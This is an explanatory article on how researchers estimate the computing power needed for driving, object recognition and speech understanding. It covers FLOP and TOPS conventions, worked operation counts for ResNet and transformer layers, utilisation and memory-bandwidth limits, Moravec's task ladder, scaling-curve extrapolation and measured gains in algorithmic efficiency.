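# How Much Computation Driving, Object Recognition and Speech Understanding Require, and How It Is Estimated

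## What an estimate of required computation measures

For decades, researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have tried to estimate how much computing power a machine needs to drive a car, recognise objects and follow speech, which most people do with little effort. Engineers need such estimates to choose a car's computer, and forecasters need them to judge whether automating a task requires faster hardware or better programs. Researchers usually count the operations performed by a program that already does the task. Where no such program exists, they study how the brain does it and try to express the brain's work in the units used to measure computers.

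Published figures for driving can differ by a factor of more than ten million. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) held that 100 million instructions per second are enough to follow a road, based on long trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon University's early self-driving vehicles. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a robotaxi computer in which the company's own chips deliver over 1,000 trillion operations per second for the first stages of sensor processing alone.

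Estimates for vision vary nearly as much. Moravec estimated that a billion calculations per second would match the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) put the figure at 10 trillion to 100 trillion, based on neural networks that predict the retina's signals.

Waymo's number is the capacity of the chips installed in a car that has no human driver to fall back on. Moravec's is a judgement of how much computation was enough to keep a vehicle on the road. The two numbers are also counts of different things. Little of either gap comes from errors in arithmetic.

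### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on two numbers that the computer stores as digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. FLOPs is the plural, and FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. The quantities are large, so people in the field write 1e10 for a 1 followed by ten zeros.

Most of a neural network's operations are part of multiply-accumulates (MACs), each of which multiplies an input by an adjustable weight and adds the product to a running total. Most people count a MAC as two operations, but some count it as one. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that its largest image classifier, ResNet-152, uses 11.3 billion "FLOPs" per image, but it counts multiply-adds, so the figure is about 23 billion under the usual convention. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute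 of deep learning models* traces the confusion to hardware that performs the multiplication and addition in a single instruction, which some measuring tools count as one operation. Chip makers' data sheets count it as two, so dividing a network's MAC count by a chip's listed operations per second gives half the true running time.

MIPS, millions of instructions per second, is the older unit for general-purpose processors. An instruction may add two numbers, but it may also fetch one from memory or jump to another part of the program, so MIPS can't be converted to FLOP/s at a fixed rate. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 roadmap to brain emulation for the Future of Humanity Institute, compared the two measures across several decades of computers and found that the conversion factor varied at least a hundredfold. A computer with special-purpose chips can also have very different MIPS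 ratings for different tasks. Moravec rated Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, at 3 million MIPS for processing chess moves and only 1,000 MIPS for anything else.

Makers of car computers advertise in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, usually on 8-bit whole numbers. Qualcomm (2024) gives the formula:

TOPS = 2 × number of MAC units × clock frequency ÷ 1 trillion

A chip with 1,000 MAC units running at a billion cycles per second therefore has 2 TOPS. Semiconductor Engineering's *One More Time* counts the multiply and the add separately but mistakenly rates the same chip at 1 TOPS. The formula gives the rate when every unit is busy on every cycle, which real programs do not achieve.

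A count of operations also doesn't specify how many bits each number has. NVIDIA rates a single robot computer, the Jetson T5000, at 2,070, 1,035 or 517 trillion operations per second, depending on the number format and on whether the rating is "sparse". A sparse rating assumes that many of a network's weights are zero and counts the multiplications the chip skips as if it had performed them. Qualcomm (2025) objects that sparsity tends to reduce accuracy and takes extra work in training, so sparse and dense ratings should not be compared directly.

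Mismatched units can distort a comparison by a factor of two, eight or a few hundred, but they cannot alone account for a factor of ten million.

### Four choices behind a figure

"Driving" covers many tasks, which require different amounts of computation. In Moravec's list of what robot vision had achieved, tracking a white line took 1 MIPS, following a road took 100, coarsely perceiving three-dimensional space took 1,000, and finding objects in clutter took 10,000. None of these tasks includes predicting what a cyclist will do. Estimates for the retina also differ partly because they assume it performs different tasks. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion; Carlsmith replies that it also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear.

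The computation required also depends on how well the machine must do the task. Kaiming He and colleagues built versions of their classifier at several depths and tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The 18-layer version needs 1.8 billion multiply-adds for one pass over an image, and its first guess was wrong 27.9% of the time. The 34-layer version needs twice as many and was wrong 25.0% of the time. Those error rates came from running each network on ten different crops of each photograph, so an estimate that pairs them with the count for one pass understates the computation by a factor of ten.

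An estimate in MIPS depends on how quickly a task must be finished as well as how much computation it takes. Moravec's estimate of 10,000 MIPS for finding objects in clutter is based on programs that took about an hour on 10-MIPS machines. An hour at 10 MIPS is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS machine executes in 3.6 seconds. The estimate therefore depends on treating a few seconds as acceptable and an hour as too long. A robot sorting parts overnight could use a much slower machine, but a car at speed could not wait 3.6 seconds.

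The choice that moves the number most is whether to count running the system or training it. Running computation is what the finished system spends each time it does the task. Training computation is the total spent once, beforehand, on setting the network's weights from examples. ResNet-152 is by now a historical system, but its figures are unusually well documented. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, puts it at about 1e10 FLOPs to classify one image and about 1e19 to train. The second figure goes back to a sum in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*:

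11.4 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million images × 128 passes ≈ 1e19 FLOPs

The factor of 2 converts multiply-adds to FLOPs. The factor of 3 accounts for running the network forward on each image and then backward to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. Epoch AI estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The remaining factors are the number of images in the collection and the number of times training went through it.

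Carlsmith describes the ratio of training to running computation as a billion. When both are measured in the same unit, the ratio is 3 × 1.2 million × 128, or about 460 million. At ten images a second, a ResNet-152 would have to run continuously for almost a year and a half to use as many operations as its training did.

Training computation is given as a total rather than a rate because training has no deadline comparable to a driver's. Training can also run on a different machine from the one that does the task. In 1998 Moravec expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in the robot, to do the learning, and every robot to receive a copy of the result. Running computation is the relevant figure for what computer a car must carry, but training computation matters more for who could have built the car's software, and when.

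### Sufficient budgets and least budgets

Carlsmith gives the analogy of someone who wants to build a brick bridge over a river and wonders how many bricks it will take. The only existing bridge contains 100,000. The minimum is therefore at most 100,000, but a better design might stand with 20,000.

A working program shows that the computation it uses is sufficient for the task at the level it achieves. To prove that the same amount is necessary, someone would have to rule out every program that uses less, including those not yet written. In image classification, the amount known to be sufficient fell quickly. VGG-19, a leading network shortly before ResNet, used 19.6 billion multiply-adds per image. ResNet-152 made fewer errors with 11.3 billion. EfficientNet-B2, a later network, uses about a billion operations per image, by Carlsmith's figure. Each count was correct for its network, but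 within a couple of years it was clear that the task didn't require as much computation as VGG-19 used.

*FlashDrive* (2026) made a vision-language-action model for driving, a network that turns camera images and language into movements, 4.7 times as fast by changing how it runs. The model went from 1.4 decisions a second, which is too slow for driving, to 6.6, which is within the range city driving requires. Before that work, anyone basing an estimate on the model would have concluded that driving required a chip nearly five times as fast.

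A program's failure at a task on a given computer is also weak evidence about how much computation the task requires, because the computer may be too small or the program may be poor. Carlsmith therefore qualifies every brain-based estimate by saying that this much computation is enough given the right software, which may be very hard to create.

The operations a program performs set an upper limit on the computation its task needs. The hardware's rating is a looser limit, because manufacturers install more capacity than the current program uses. The extra capacity leaves room for later programs and lets the computer keep working if a part fails. Waymo, for example, builds its computer as two engines, either of which can take over if the other develops a fault.

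### Memory, bandwidth and latency

A computer needs enough memory capacity to hold the program's data and enough memory bandwidth to move that data to the arithmetic units quickly enough. Carlsmith's budgets in FLOP/s explicitly assume that these and all other resources are adequate, and he notes that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in practice.

The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of the human brain but had nowhere to store the strengths of its connections, which would have taken some 10,000 terabytes. His program therefore had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step, which took more operations but less memory.

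Memory bandwidth is the more common limit today. In 1998 Moravec could treat memory and speed as nearly interchangeable, because computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. The Jetson T5000 has 128 billion bytes of memory and a dense 8-bit rating of 517 trillion operations per second, or about one byte for every 4,000 operations per second. It can read 273 billion bytes per second from memory, so reading all of its memory once takes almost half a second.

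*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) shows what this does to an estimate. The paper treats a network as a series of blocks and takes the time for each block to be the larger of two quantities:

- operations in the block ÷ operations per second
- bytes moved for the block ÷ bytes per second

For a desktop graphics card with 210 trillion FLOP/s and 1,792 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the calculated times for the blocks add up to 108 milliseconds, limited by arithmetic. The Jetson has a higher arithmetic rate in the same number format, 250 trillion FLOP/s, so scaling by FLOP/s alone would give about 91 milliseconds. Its calculated time is 340 milliseconds because its memory bandwidth is only 273 gigabytes per second. These calculated times are theoretical minimums, and the real program took 225 milliseconds on the desktop card, about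 twice the calculated time.

The reason is how often the chip can use each byte it fetches. To keep its arithmetic units busy at those rates, the Jetson must perform about 900 operations per byte. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) puts the part of a robot-control model that generates movements at 54 operations per byte, which would leave about 94% of the Jetson's arithmetic capacity idle. A data centre can raise the number by using each weight it fetches for many users' requests, but a car or a robot has only its own next decision to compute.

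More memory bandwidth would not remove every bottleneck. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) measured such models on computers small enough to fit in a robot and found that memory bandwidth limits the generation of movements, the quality of the low-level code limits image processing, and the ordinary processor (CPU) limits input preparation. For large language models, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) likewise recommends that hardware designers prioritize memory and the delay in links between chips over arithmetic.

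Latency, the time between an input's arrival and the system's response, is a separate requirement. Two chips that process alternate camera frames handle twice as many frames per second as one chip, but each frame still takes just as long to process. Waymo therefore tracks the delay from "pixels-to-actuation" separately from raw computing power.

### The basic formula

With the task, the level of performance and the program settled, the running computation follows from one multiplication:

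required rate (FLOP/s) = operations per input (FLOPs) × inputs per second

Carlsmith estimates that matching a person's speed at object recognition takes about 1e10 FLOP/s, because an efficient classifier needs about 1e9 FLOPs per image and people can recognise about ten images a second.

The product is an average rate, which is enough only if the computer can spend the full tenth of a second between images on each one. If the answer has to come within a hundredth of a second, the computer must do the same billion operations in that time. That requires 1e11 FLOP/s, ten times as much, and the computer is then idle 90% of the time.

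## Counting the operations of a program that does the task

Anyone who has a neural network's layout can work out on paper how many operations it performs on each input. Getting from there to a choice of computer takes four steps:

1. Choose a program that does the task well enough, and fix the size of its input.
2. Count the MACs in every layer for one input, add them up, and double the total to get FLOPs.
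3. Multiply by the number of inputs per second.
4. Divide by the utilisation, which is the rate a chip sustains on a real program divided by its peak rate. The result is the peak rate to look for on a data sheet.

Step 2 is tedious, but mistakes in it rarely exceed a factor of four. A bad guess in step 4 can make the answer wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### One convolutional layer

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Its input is a stack of grids of numbers called channels. A colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue. At each position, a filter multiplies every number beneath it, in every channel, by a weight and adds up the products. The sum is one number of the output, and each filter fills one output channel. So:

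MACs = output height × output width × output channels × input channels × filter height × filter width

The 34-layer classifier by He and colleagues has layers with 64 channels in, 64 channels out, a 56 × 56 output and 3 × 3 filters:

56 × 56 × 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 115,605,504 MACs

That is about 231 million FLOPs. The layer has only 36,864 weights, but it uses each one 3,136 times, once for every position in the output.

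The rest of the network needs little extra work. Whenever the designers halved the height and width of the grids, they doubled the number of channels, which leaves the product unchanged. Of the 32 layers with 3 × 3 filters, 29 therefore cost the same. The three layers where the size changes cost half as much, because they still have the smaller number of input channels. The first layer has 7 × 7 filters over three colours and costs 118 million MACs, and the last, which turns 512 numbers into 1,000 category scores, costs half a million:

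29 × 115.6 million + 3 × 57.8 million + 118 million + 0.5 million ≈ 3.64 billion MACs

That matches the published count of 3.6 billion.

The sum leaves out the operations that add a constant to each output number and apply a simple function to it, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. For each number, these come to less than 1% of the 1,152 operations in the convolution.

Calculated operation counts agree fairly well with measured ones. Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Pagoda*, calculated the operations of five networks and compared the results with readings from the counters built into a graphics processor (GPU). For 64 images through the 50-layer ResNet, they calculated 527 billion FLOPs and measured 580 billion. For MobileNetV3, a much smaller network, they calculated 29 billion and measured 46 billion. The GPU multiplies in blocks 64 or 128 numbers wide. Many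 of MobileNet's layers are too narrow to fill a block, so the GPU pads them and multiplies the padding too. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, found that padding adds 2–3% on average for large matrices of convenient sizes but can add more than 50% for very small ones. A network designed to save operations can therefore save fewer on a real chip than its calculated count suggests.

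### A transformer

Transformers are the networks behind today's language models and many newer models for speech and robot control. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which may be fragments of words, patches of an image or slices of sound. Each weight normally takes part in one MAC per token, which gives a simple rule:

FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets an exercise that shows where the parameters are. Its model represents each token as 4,096 numbers and has 64 layers. Each layer has three matrices of 4,096 × 16,384 weights (201 million in all) and four of 4,096 × 4,096 (67 million). The layers together have 17.2 billion weights. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens adds two tables of 131 million each, but the model only looks things up in one of them, which takes no multiplication.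 That leaves 17.3 billion weights in use, or about 35 billion FLOPs per token. (The textbook rounds the dimensions down and gets 16 billion parameters.)

The rule omits attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others and mixes in information from the relevant ones. Attention multiplies tokens by tokens, so its cost depends on how much text, sound or video the model has in view:

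attention FLOPs for a new token ≈ 4 × tokens in view × width × layers

With 8,192 tokens in view, the example model uses 4 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 64 ≈ 8.6 billion FLOPs for attention, a quarter of the number it uses for its layers' weights. For a model of these proportions, the ratio of attention FLOPs to weight FLOPs is the number of tokens in view divided by eight times the width, so the two are equal in the example model at about 33,000 tokens. Attention adds little for short inputs. *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model reading 1,024 tokens uses 142 trillion FLOPs for the weights and less than 3 trillion for attention.

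The word "active" is needed because mixture-of-experts models have many alternative blocks of weights in each layer and send each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. It therefore needs roughly 6 billion FLOPs per token, although all 30 billion parameters must be in memory.

For a transformer, the input rate in step 3 is the total number of tokens the model reads and writes per second. A model that reads 2,000 tokens of camera images to write a 20-token answer does almost all of its arithmetic on the images.

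### Utilisation

At 30 images a second, the 34-layer classifier needs 3.64 billion × 2 × 30 ≈ 220 billion FLOP/s. The chip's peak rate has to be 1.1 trillion FLOP/s if it runs at 20% utilisation, or 22 trillion FLOP/s if it runs at 1%.

Training usually uses a chip efficiently because the program can process large batches of examples at once. But when Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA reviewed a group of the company's own large clusters, training utilisation averaged about 20% over two weeks. They consider 35–50% healthy.

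Running a finished model can be far less efficient. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation*, ran a speech model of about 8 billion parameters on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip with a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. The original software handled one request at a time and produced 52.7 tokens a second at 0.096% utilisation. With the same model and chip, their new software handled up to 512 requests together and produced 5,694.5 tokens a second at 9.95% utilisation.

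Most of this idleness is again time spent waiting for memory, since a model that writes one token at a time for one user performs only two operations with each weight the chip fetches. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the utilisation of data-centre GPUs at this work in single-digit percentages. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives an identity that predicts the figure:

arithmetic utilisation ÷ memory utilisation = program's FLOPs per byte ÷ chip's FLOPs per byte

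The chip's FLOPs per byte is its peak arithmetic rate divided by its peak memory bandwidth. In the paper's example, a model serving 64 requests at once performs 11 FLOPs per byte on a chip that could perform 74. When the program uses 80% of the memory bandwidth, it reaches 12% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate. Better software could raise that only to about 15% unless it also moved fewer bytes per operation.

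Reading input moves far fewer bytes per FLOP than writing output, because the chip can apply each weight it fetches to all the input tokens. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that writing moves about 100 times as many bytes per FLOP as reading in the Qwen3 model. An estimate should therefore use separate utilisation figures for the two phases.

Memory bandwidth doesn't explain all of the time a model takes, though. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed a 7-billion-parameter model generating text for a single user. Each token took 17 milliseconds on an H100 and 63 on the L4, a much smaller and cheaper chip. At 14 billion FLOPs per token, the H100 ran at less than 0.1% of its peak, close to what Wang and colleagues measured with one request at a time. But it also used a smaller share of its memory bandwidth than the other chips tested, so something else took up part of the time.

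Software also affects utilisation. In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same 16 GPUs with two popular training programs. After an automated search had tuned the settings of each, one program took 0.44 seconds per training step and the other took 1.50. A utilisation figure measured for one combination of chip, model and software may therefore be several times too high or too low for another.

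For small robot computers, the theoretical peak may also be doubtful. Prashanthi and colleagues ran large matrix multiplications, about the most favourable work there is, on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin. They reached 14.7 trillion FLOP/s, about a third of the theoretical 42 trillion, and 80% of the theoretical memory bandwidth. They warn that deriving a 32-bit peak from NVIDIA's advertised 8-bit rating may overstate it, so the computer may have come closer to its real peak than these figures suggest.

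An assumption of 20–40% is defensible for image networks that process several frames together. Memory bandwidth is a better starting point for a model that writes tokens for one user, with the arithmetic rate as a secondary check.

### When the program is secret

Companies often keep their networks' layouts to themselves. An outsider who knows the chip and can measure how many inputs it processes per second can still set an upper bound:

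operations per input ≤ chip's peak rate ÷ inputs per second

The bound holds because no program can perform more operations than the chip is capable of, but it can be far above the true count. The speech model that Wang and colleagues ran needs about 16 billion FLOPs per token. Someone who knew only that it ran on an H100 at 52.7 tokens a second, the original software's speed, would calculate a bound of 19 trillion FLOPs per token, more than 1,000 times the true count. At the faster software's 5,694.5 tokens a second, the bound would be 174 billion, about ten times the true count. The ratio of the bound to the true count is one divided by the utilisation, so the method works best on systems whose operators have a strong financial reason to keep the chip busy.

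Memory bandwidth can give a much tighter bound than a chip's operations rating for models that generate tokens. Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, reports that the Jetson T5000 produces 150.8 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, while handling up to eight requests at once. An outsider who didn't know the model's size could divide the chip's highest dense rating, 1,035 trillion operations per second, by 150.8 and get a bound of 6.9 trillion operations per token, about 430 times the true 16 billion.

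The memory calculation assumes that each pass through the model produces at most one token for each of eight requests, so the chip makes at least 19 passes a second. It can read 273 billion bytes a second, so it reads at most 14.5 billion bytes per pass. Even if each weight takes only 4 bits, that is at most 29 billion weights, or 58 billion FLOPs per token. This bound is less than four times the true figure. It fails if the software drafts several tokens ahead and checks them in a single pass, as some systems do.

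The outsider can also lower the bound if they know which parts of the chip the program uses. *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026) divides the Jetson Orin NX's advertised 100 TOPS into 60 for the GPU and 20 for each of two separate accelerators, so the bound for a program that runs only on the GPU is 40% lower.

### Common mistakes

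Counting tools differ on whether a MAC is one operation or two. The *flops counter* in MMCV, a widely used computer-vision library, counts it as one, and the *FLOPs Tool* from Horizon Robotics, a maker of car chips, counts it as two. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) found published counts for the same network that differed by factors of two to four. Running a tool on the 34-layer ResNet shows which convention it uses. The result is about 3.6 billion if the tool counts a MAC as one operation and about 7.3 billion if it counts a MAC as two.

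A formula written for one kind of network can also give the wrong operation count for another. One training job in the review by Pedersen and colleagues had a reported utilisation of 54%, among the best in the fleet, but hardware counters measured 26%. The software's formula didn't suit the model's unusual design and had inflated the operation count about threefold.

Number formats cause larger errors. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) gives two ratings for the Jetson AGX Orin: about 5.3 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 275 trillion on 8-bit numbers with sparsity. Both ratings are correct, though they differ by a factor of 52. Switching a program to the shorter format doesn't guarantee a matching speed-up. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), fruit detectors on a Jetson Orin Nano processed 67 to 75 images a second with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit versions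 used 12–14% less energy per image but lost considerably more accuracy.

Sparsity affects the program's count as well as the chip's rating. AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, performs 724 million MACs per image, according to *Accelerating CNN inference on FPGAs* (2018). *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counts 410 million that don't multiply by zero, and 58 million after researchers removed the less useful weights. A chip that can't skip zeros has to do all 724 million. The full count should be compared with a chip's dense rating, and a sparse rating is appropriate only if the network has zeros in a pattern that the chip can skip.

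These errors multiply, and they are usually in the same direction. The headline rating of the Jetson T5000, for sparse 4-bit work, is eight times its dense 16-bit rate. A buyer who uses the headline figure for a dense 16-bit network, mistakes a count of MACs for FLOPs, and overlooks a utilisation of 20% will expect the computer to run the network 8 × 2 × 5 = 80 times as fast as it does.

### Moravec's ladder of tasks

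In 1998 nobody could look up the operation count of a standard vision network. Moravec based the list of robot-vision tasks on working programs and demonstrations instead. The full list has five rungs:

| MIPS | Task | Evidence | Outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background | Finely hand-crafted programs | Anything that isn't a simple, high-contrast feature |
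| 10 | Follow complex grey-scale patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans | Knowing what the patch shows |
| 100 | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Long Navlab trips | Traffic, signs and junctions |
| 1,000 | Coarse three-dimensional awareness | Medium-resolution stereo vision programs, including Moravec's own | Naming the objects |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Bin-picking and high-resolution stereo demonstrations | Doing it at the speed of a moving vehicle |

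The evidence is weaker for the higher figures. Weapons and vehicles in use support the figures of 10 and 100 MIPS, but the 10,000 MIPS figure is only an extrapolation from hour-long runs on much slower machines.

The rungs also match the speeds of the computers that researchers had. Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and that personal computers then reached 10 MIPS by 1993, 30 by 1995 and over 100 in 1997. Programs that could follow a road on 100 MIPS appeared at about the time that 100 MIPS became affordable. Moravec takes this as a sign that computing power had been holding the field back. But the same pattern would appear if programmers used whatever speed they had, in which case some rungs are higher than the tasks require. The 1-MIPS rung is probably the closest to a true minimum, because its programmers had to use every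 instruction efficiently.

The convolution formula can be used to check Moravec's estimate for finding a bright line. Sliding a single 3 × 3 filter over a 100 × 100 grey image takes 90,000 MACs. At ten images a second, that comes to 1.8 million FLOP/s, roughly Moravec's figure. A program that only has to find a bright line can still work this way and needs no more computation now than it did then.

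A 100-MIPS computer is far too slow to steer using a general-purpose image network. MobileNetV3, the smallest that Prashanthi and colleagues measured, takes about 460 million FLOPs per image by their calculation. If one instruction did the work of one FLOP, the computer would need about four and a half seconds for each image. The road-following programs processed ten images a second, which left only about 10 million instructions for each image. That was enough because they only had to find the road.

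The comparison is different at the top of the ladder, where the bin-picking demonstrations took about 36 billion instructions per scene. YOLO-v8n, a small network that finds and labels everyday objects in photographs, takes 8.8 billion FLOPs per image by the same authors' count. The tasks differ, since a bin-picking program must locate a part in three dimensions so that a gripper can reach it, while YOLO-v8n draws boxes on a flat picture but recognises many kinds of object. Instructions and FLOPs aren't interchangeable either, but a factor of about four is small by the standards of these estimates.

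YOLO-v8n does a quarter of the older program's work per scene, but it needs more computation per second because it processes scenes much faster. At 30 images a second, it needs 265 billion FLOP/s, about 26 times the 10 billion instructions per second on Moravec's top rung. It processes 108 scenes in the 3.6 seconds that a 10,000-MIPS machine would spend on one with the older program.

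## Adjusting the count for higher accuracy and for better programs

An operation count describes one program at the time someone measured it. The estimate for the task has to be higher than the count if the program still makes too many errors. It should be lower if the program is a few years old, because a newer one can probably do as well with fewer operations. The upward adjustment is less certain because it extends a trend to an accuracy that no program has reached.

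### Fitting a scaling curve

A scaling curve relates a system's error to the computation it uses. Researchers usually assume a power law:

error = a × computation^(−b)

On a chart with logarithmic axes, this relation is a straight line with a slope of −b. To use it, plot the existing programs, draw the best line through them and follow it down to the target error. The last step amounts to:

computation needed = present computation × (present error ÷ target error)^α, where α = 1 ÷ b

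Two of the image classifiers by He and colleagues are enough for a worked example. The 18-layer network uses 1.8 billion MACs per pass and was wrong on 27.9% of photographs. The 34-layer network uses 3.6 billion and was wrong on 25.0%. So:

b = log(27.9 ÷ 25.0) ÷ log(3.6 ÷ 1.8) ≈ 0.158, and α ≈ 6.32

The same team's 152-layer network provides a check. At 11.3 billion MACs, the line predicts an error of 20.9%, and the measured error was 21.4%. For a target of 5%, the line gives:

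(25.0 ÷ 5)^6.32 ≈ 26,000 times the computation of the 34-layer network, or 9.4e13 MACs per pass

At ten passes a second, that is about 1.9e15 FLOP/s. But the three networks span only a factor of six in computation, and the estimate extends their trend by a factor of 26,000.

The curve may also flatten somewhere along the way. Some ImageNet photographs have the wrong label, and others show several objects but have a label for only one. More computation does little to help a network guess such labels. A camera can also miss information that the task depends on. To allow for this, researchers add a floor to the formula:

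error = floor + a × computation^(−b)

If the floor is 4%, the curve can still pass through the first two points, and it predicts 21.0% for the 152-layer network, almost the same as before. But reaching 5% then requires cutting the error above the floor from 21 percentage points to 1, which takes about 12 million times the computation instead of 26,000 times. If the floor is 5% or higher, no amount of computation will reach 5%. Measurements between 21% and 28% error can hardly distinguish these cases.

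### Curves for a whole field

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues fitted scaling curves to published results from many research groups instead of one family of networks. They started with 1,058 papers, and Thompson and colleagues revised the study in 2022 with 1,527. Few of the papers reported their computation, and only 91 of the 785 models in the larger collection were described in enough detail to count operations. For others, the team multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time, which gives the hardware's capacity and ignores how much of it was used.

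The last column of this table follows from the exponent, since halving the error takes 2^α times the computation.

| Task | Version | What the study measured | Exponent α (95% interval) | Computation to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 2020 | Operations per pass | 9 (7–13.9) | 500 times |
| | 2020 | Capacity of training hardware | about 14 | 16,000 times |
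| | 2022 | Training operations | 12.1 (10.6–14.1) | 4,400 times |
| | 2022 | Capacity of training hardware | 10.8 (9.5–12.3) | 1,800 times |
| Finding objects in the COCO photographs | 2020 | Capacity of training hardware | about 50 | 1e15 times |
| | 2022 | Capacity of training hardware | 16.0 (13.0–21.3) | 66,000 times |
| Transcribing telephone speech | both | Too few reports to fit a curve | none | unknown |

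The team found 90 speech papers, but these gave details of the training hardware for only seven models and an operation count for none. An exponent for speech therefore has to come from experiments on a single family of models. The same is true for driving, where researchers have fitted curves to particular models.

Small errors in the exponent matter more the further the target is from present performance. Adding 1 to the exponent doubles the computation needed to halve the error rate, but it multiplies the computation needed for a tenfold cut by ten. With the 2022 interval for ImageNet, 10.6 to 14.1, halving the error rate takes between 1,500 and 17,500 times the computation. For a tenfold cut, the two ends differ by a factor of about 3,000. The revision's text rounds the slope to 0.08, which raises the estimate for a halving from 4,400 times to 5,800.

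The estimate depends even more on the shape of the curve. Thompson and colleagues also tried a curve in which computation grows exponentially as the error falls. It fitted the ImageNet results only somewhat worse, explaining 62% of the variation against 71% for the power law. For an error of 1%, the power law gives 1e33 training FLOPs and the exponential curve gives 1e92.

Most of these exponents are for training computation, but the revision also compares networks by operations per pass, the relevant measure for estimating the computation needed to run a network. On that measure, the exponent for the whole field is 12.2, about twice the 6.32 in the worked example. Cutting error from 25% to 5% then takes 340 million times the computation, which is 13,000 times as much as the first answer.

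Thompson and colleagues argue that a family of networks can appear to scale well because its small members are poor. If a design works badly when shrunk, error falls steeply from the small version to the large one, but that steep fall is a poor guide to what happens at even larger sizes. Their example is NASNet, a family with a reported exponent of 5.3. If that trend had continued, a NASNet with as much computation as one of the largest vision networks of the time would have had an error of 6.85%, more than two points better than the record. Nobody has built such a network. EfficientNets, which were close to the best available at most sizes, have an exponent of 12.3, almost the same as the field's.

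The field-wide method also has a weakness, because a collection of papers mixes good designs with bad ones, whereas experiments that vary only a model's size isolate the effect of computation. A commenter on *Preprint The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, an Alignment Forum post, complained that the paper's first version ignored earlier scaling research. The revision partly addresses the problem by refitting the curve to the most efficient 10% of models, which hardly changes the exponent, at 11.9. A known network's own curve is the better guide for a modest extension of that network, but the field's exponent is safer for a large one because it comes from results over a much wider range.

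### How the forecasts fared

The 2020 version estimated that cutting the error on COCO to 30% would take 1e32 FLOPs of training. Two years later, the revised estimate was 1e23, a billion times less. The estimate for 5% error on ImageNet fell from 1e28 FLOPs to 1e26, and its price from about 100 billion dollars to about 1 billion. Between the two versions, the record ImageNet error fell from 11.5% to 9.0%. According to the 2020 curve, that improvement should have taken about 30 times as much computation. On the revised curve, reaching 9.0% takes roughly 1e23 FLOPs, the same amount the old curve gave for 11.5%.

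Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay for the most expensive targets. They offered the figures to show how much more efficient programs and hardware would have to become. They also forecast, more broadly, that deep learning would soon run into its computational limits. That hasn't happened, but they were right that the best results would keep getting more expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running the best available language model on three standard tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

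### How fast programs improve

As programs improve, they need less computation to reach a given level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured this by training newer networks until they matched AlexNet, a 2012 network, by having the right category among their first five guesses for 79.1% of photographs. By 2019, EfficientNet-B0 needed only one forty-fourth of AlexNet's training operations, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Hardware following Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement, would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period. The two gains multiply, so training to AlexNet's level would have become about 480 times as efficient.

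Most of the 44-fold saving applies only to training, because it came from making fewer passes through the photographs. EfficientNet-B0 needed one twenty-second as many passes as AlexNet and used half as many operations on each photograph. Among the networks that set training records, two versions of ShuffleNet used the fewest operations per photograph, 1/5.5 as many as AlexNet. Someone choosing a computer to run an AlexNet-level classifier in 2019 could therefore have divided the 2012 count by about five, but the study doesn't support dividing it by 44.

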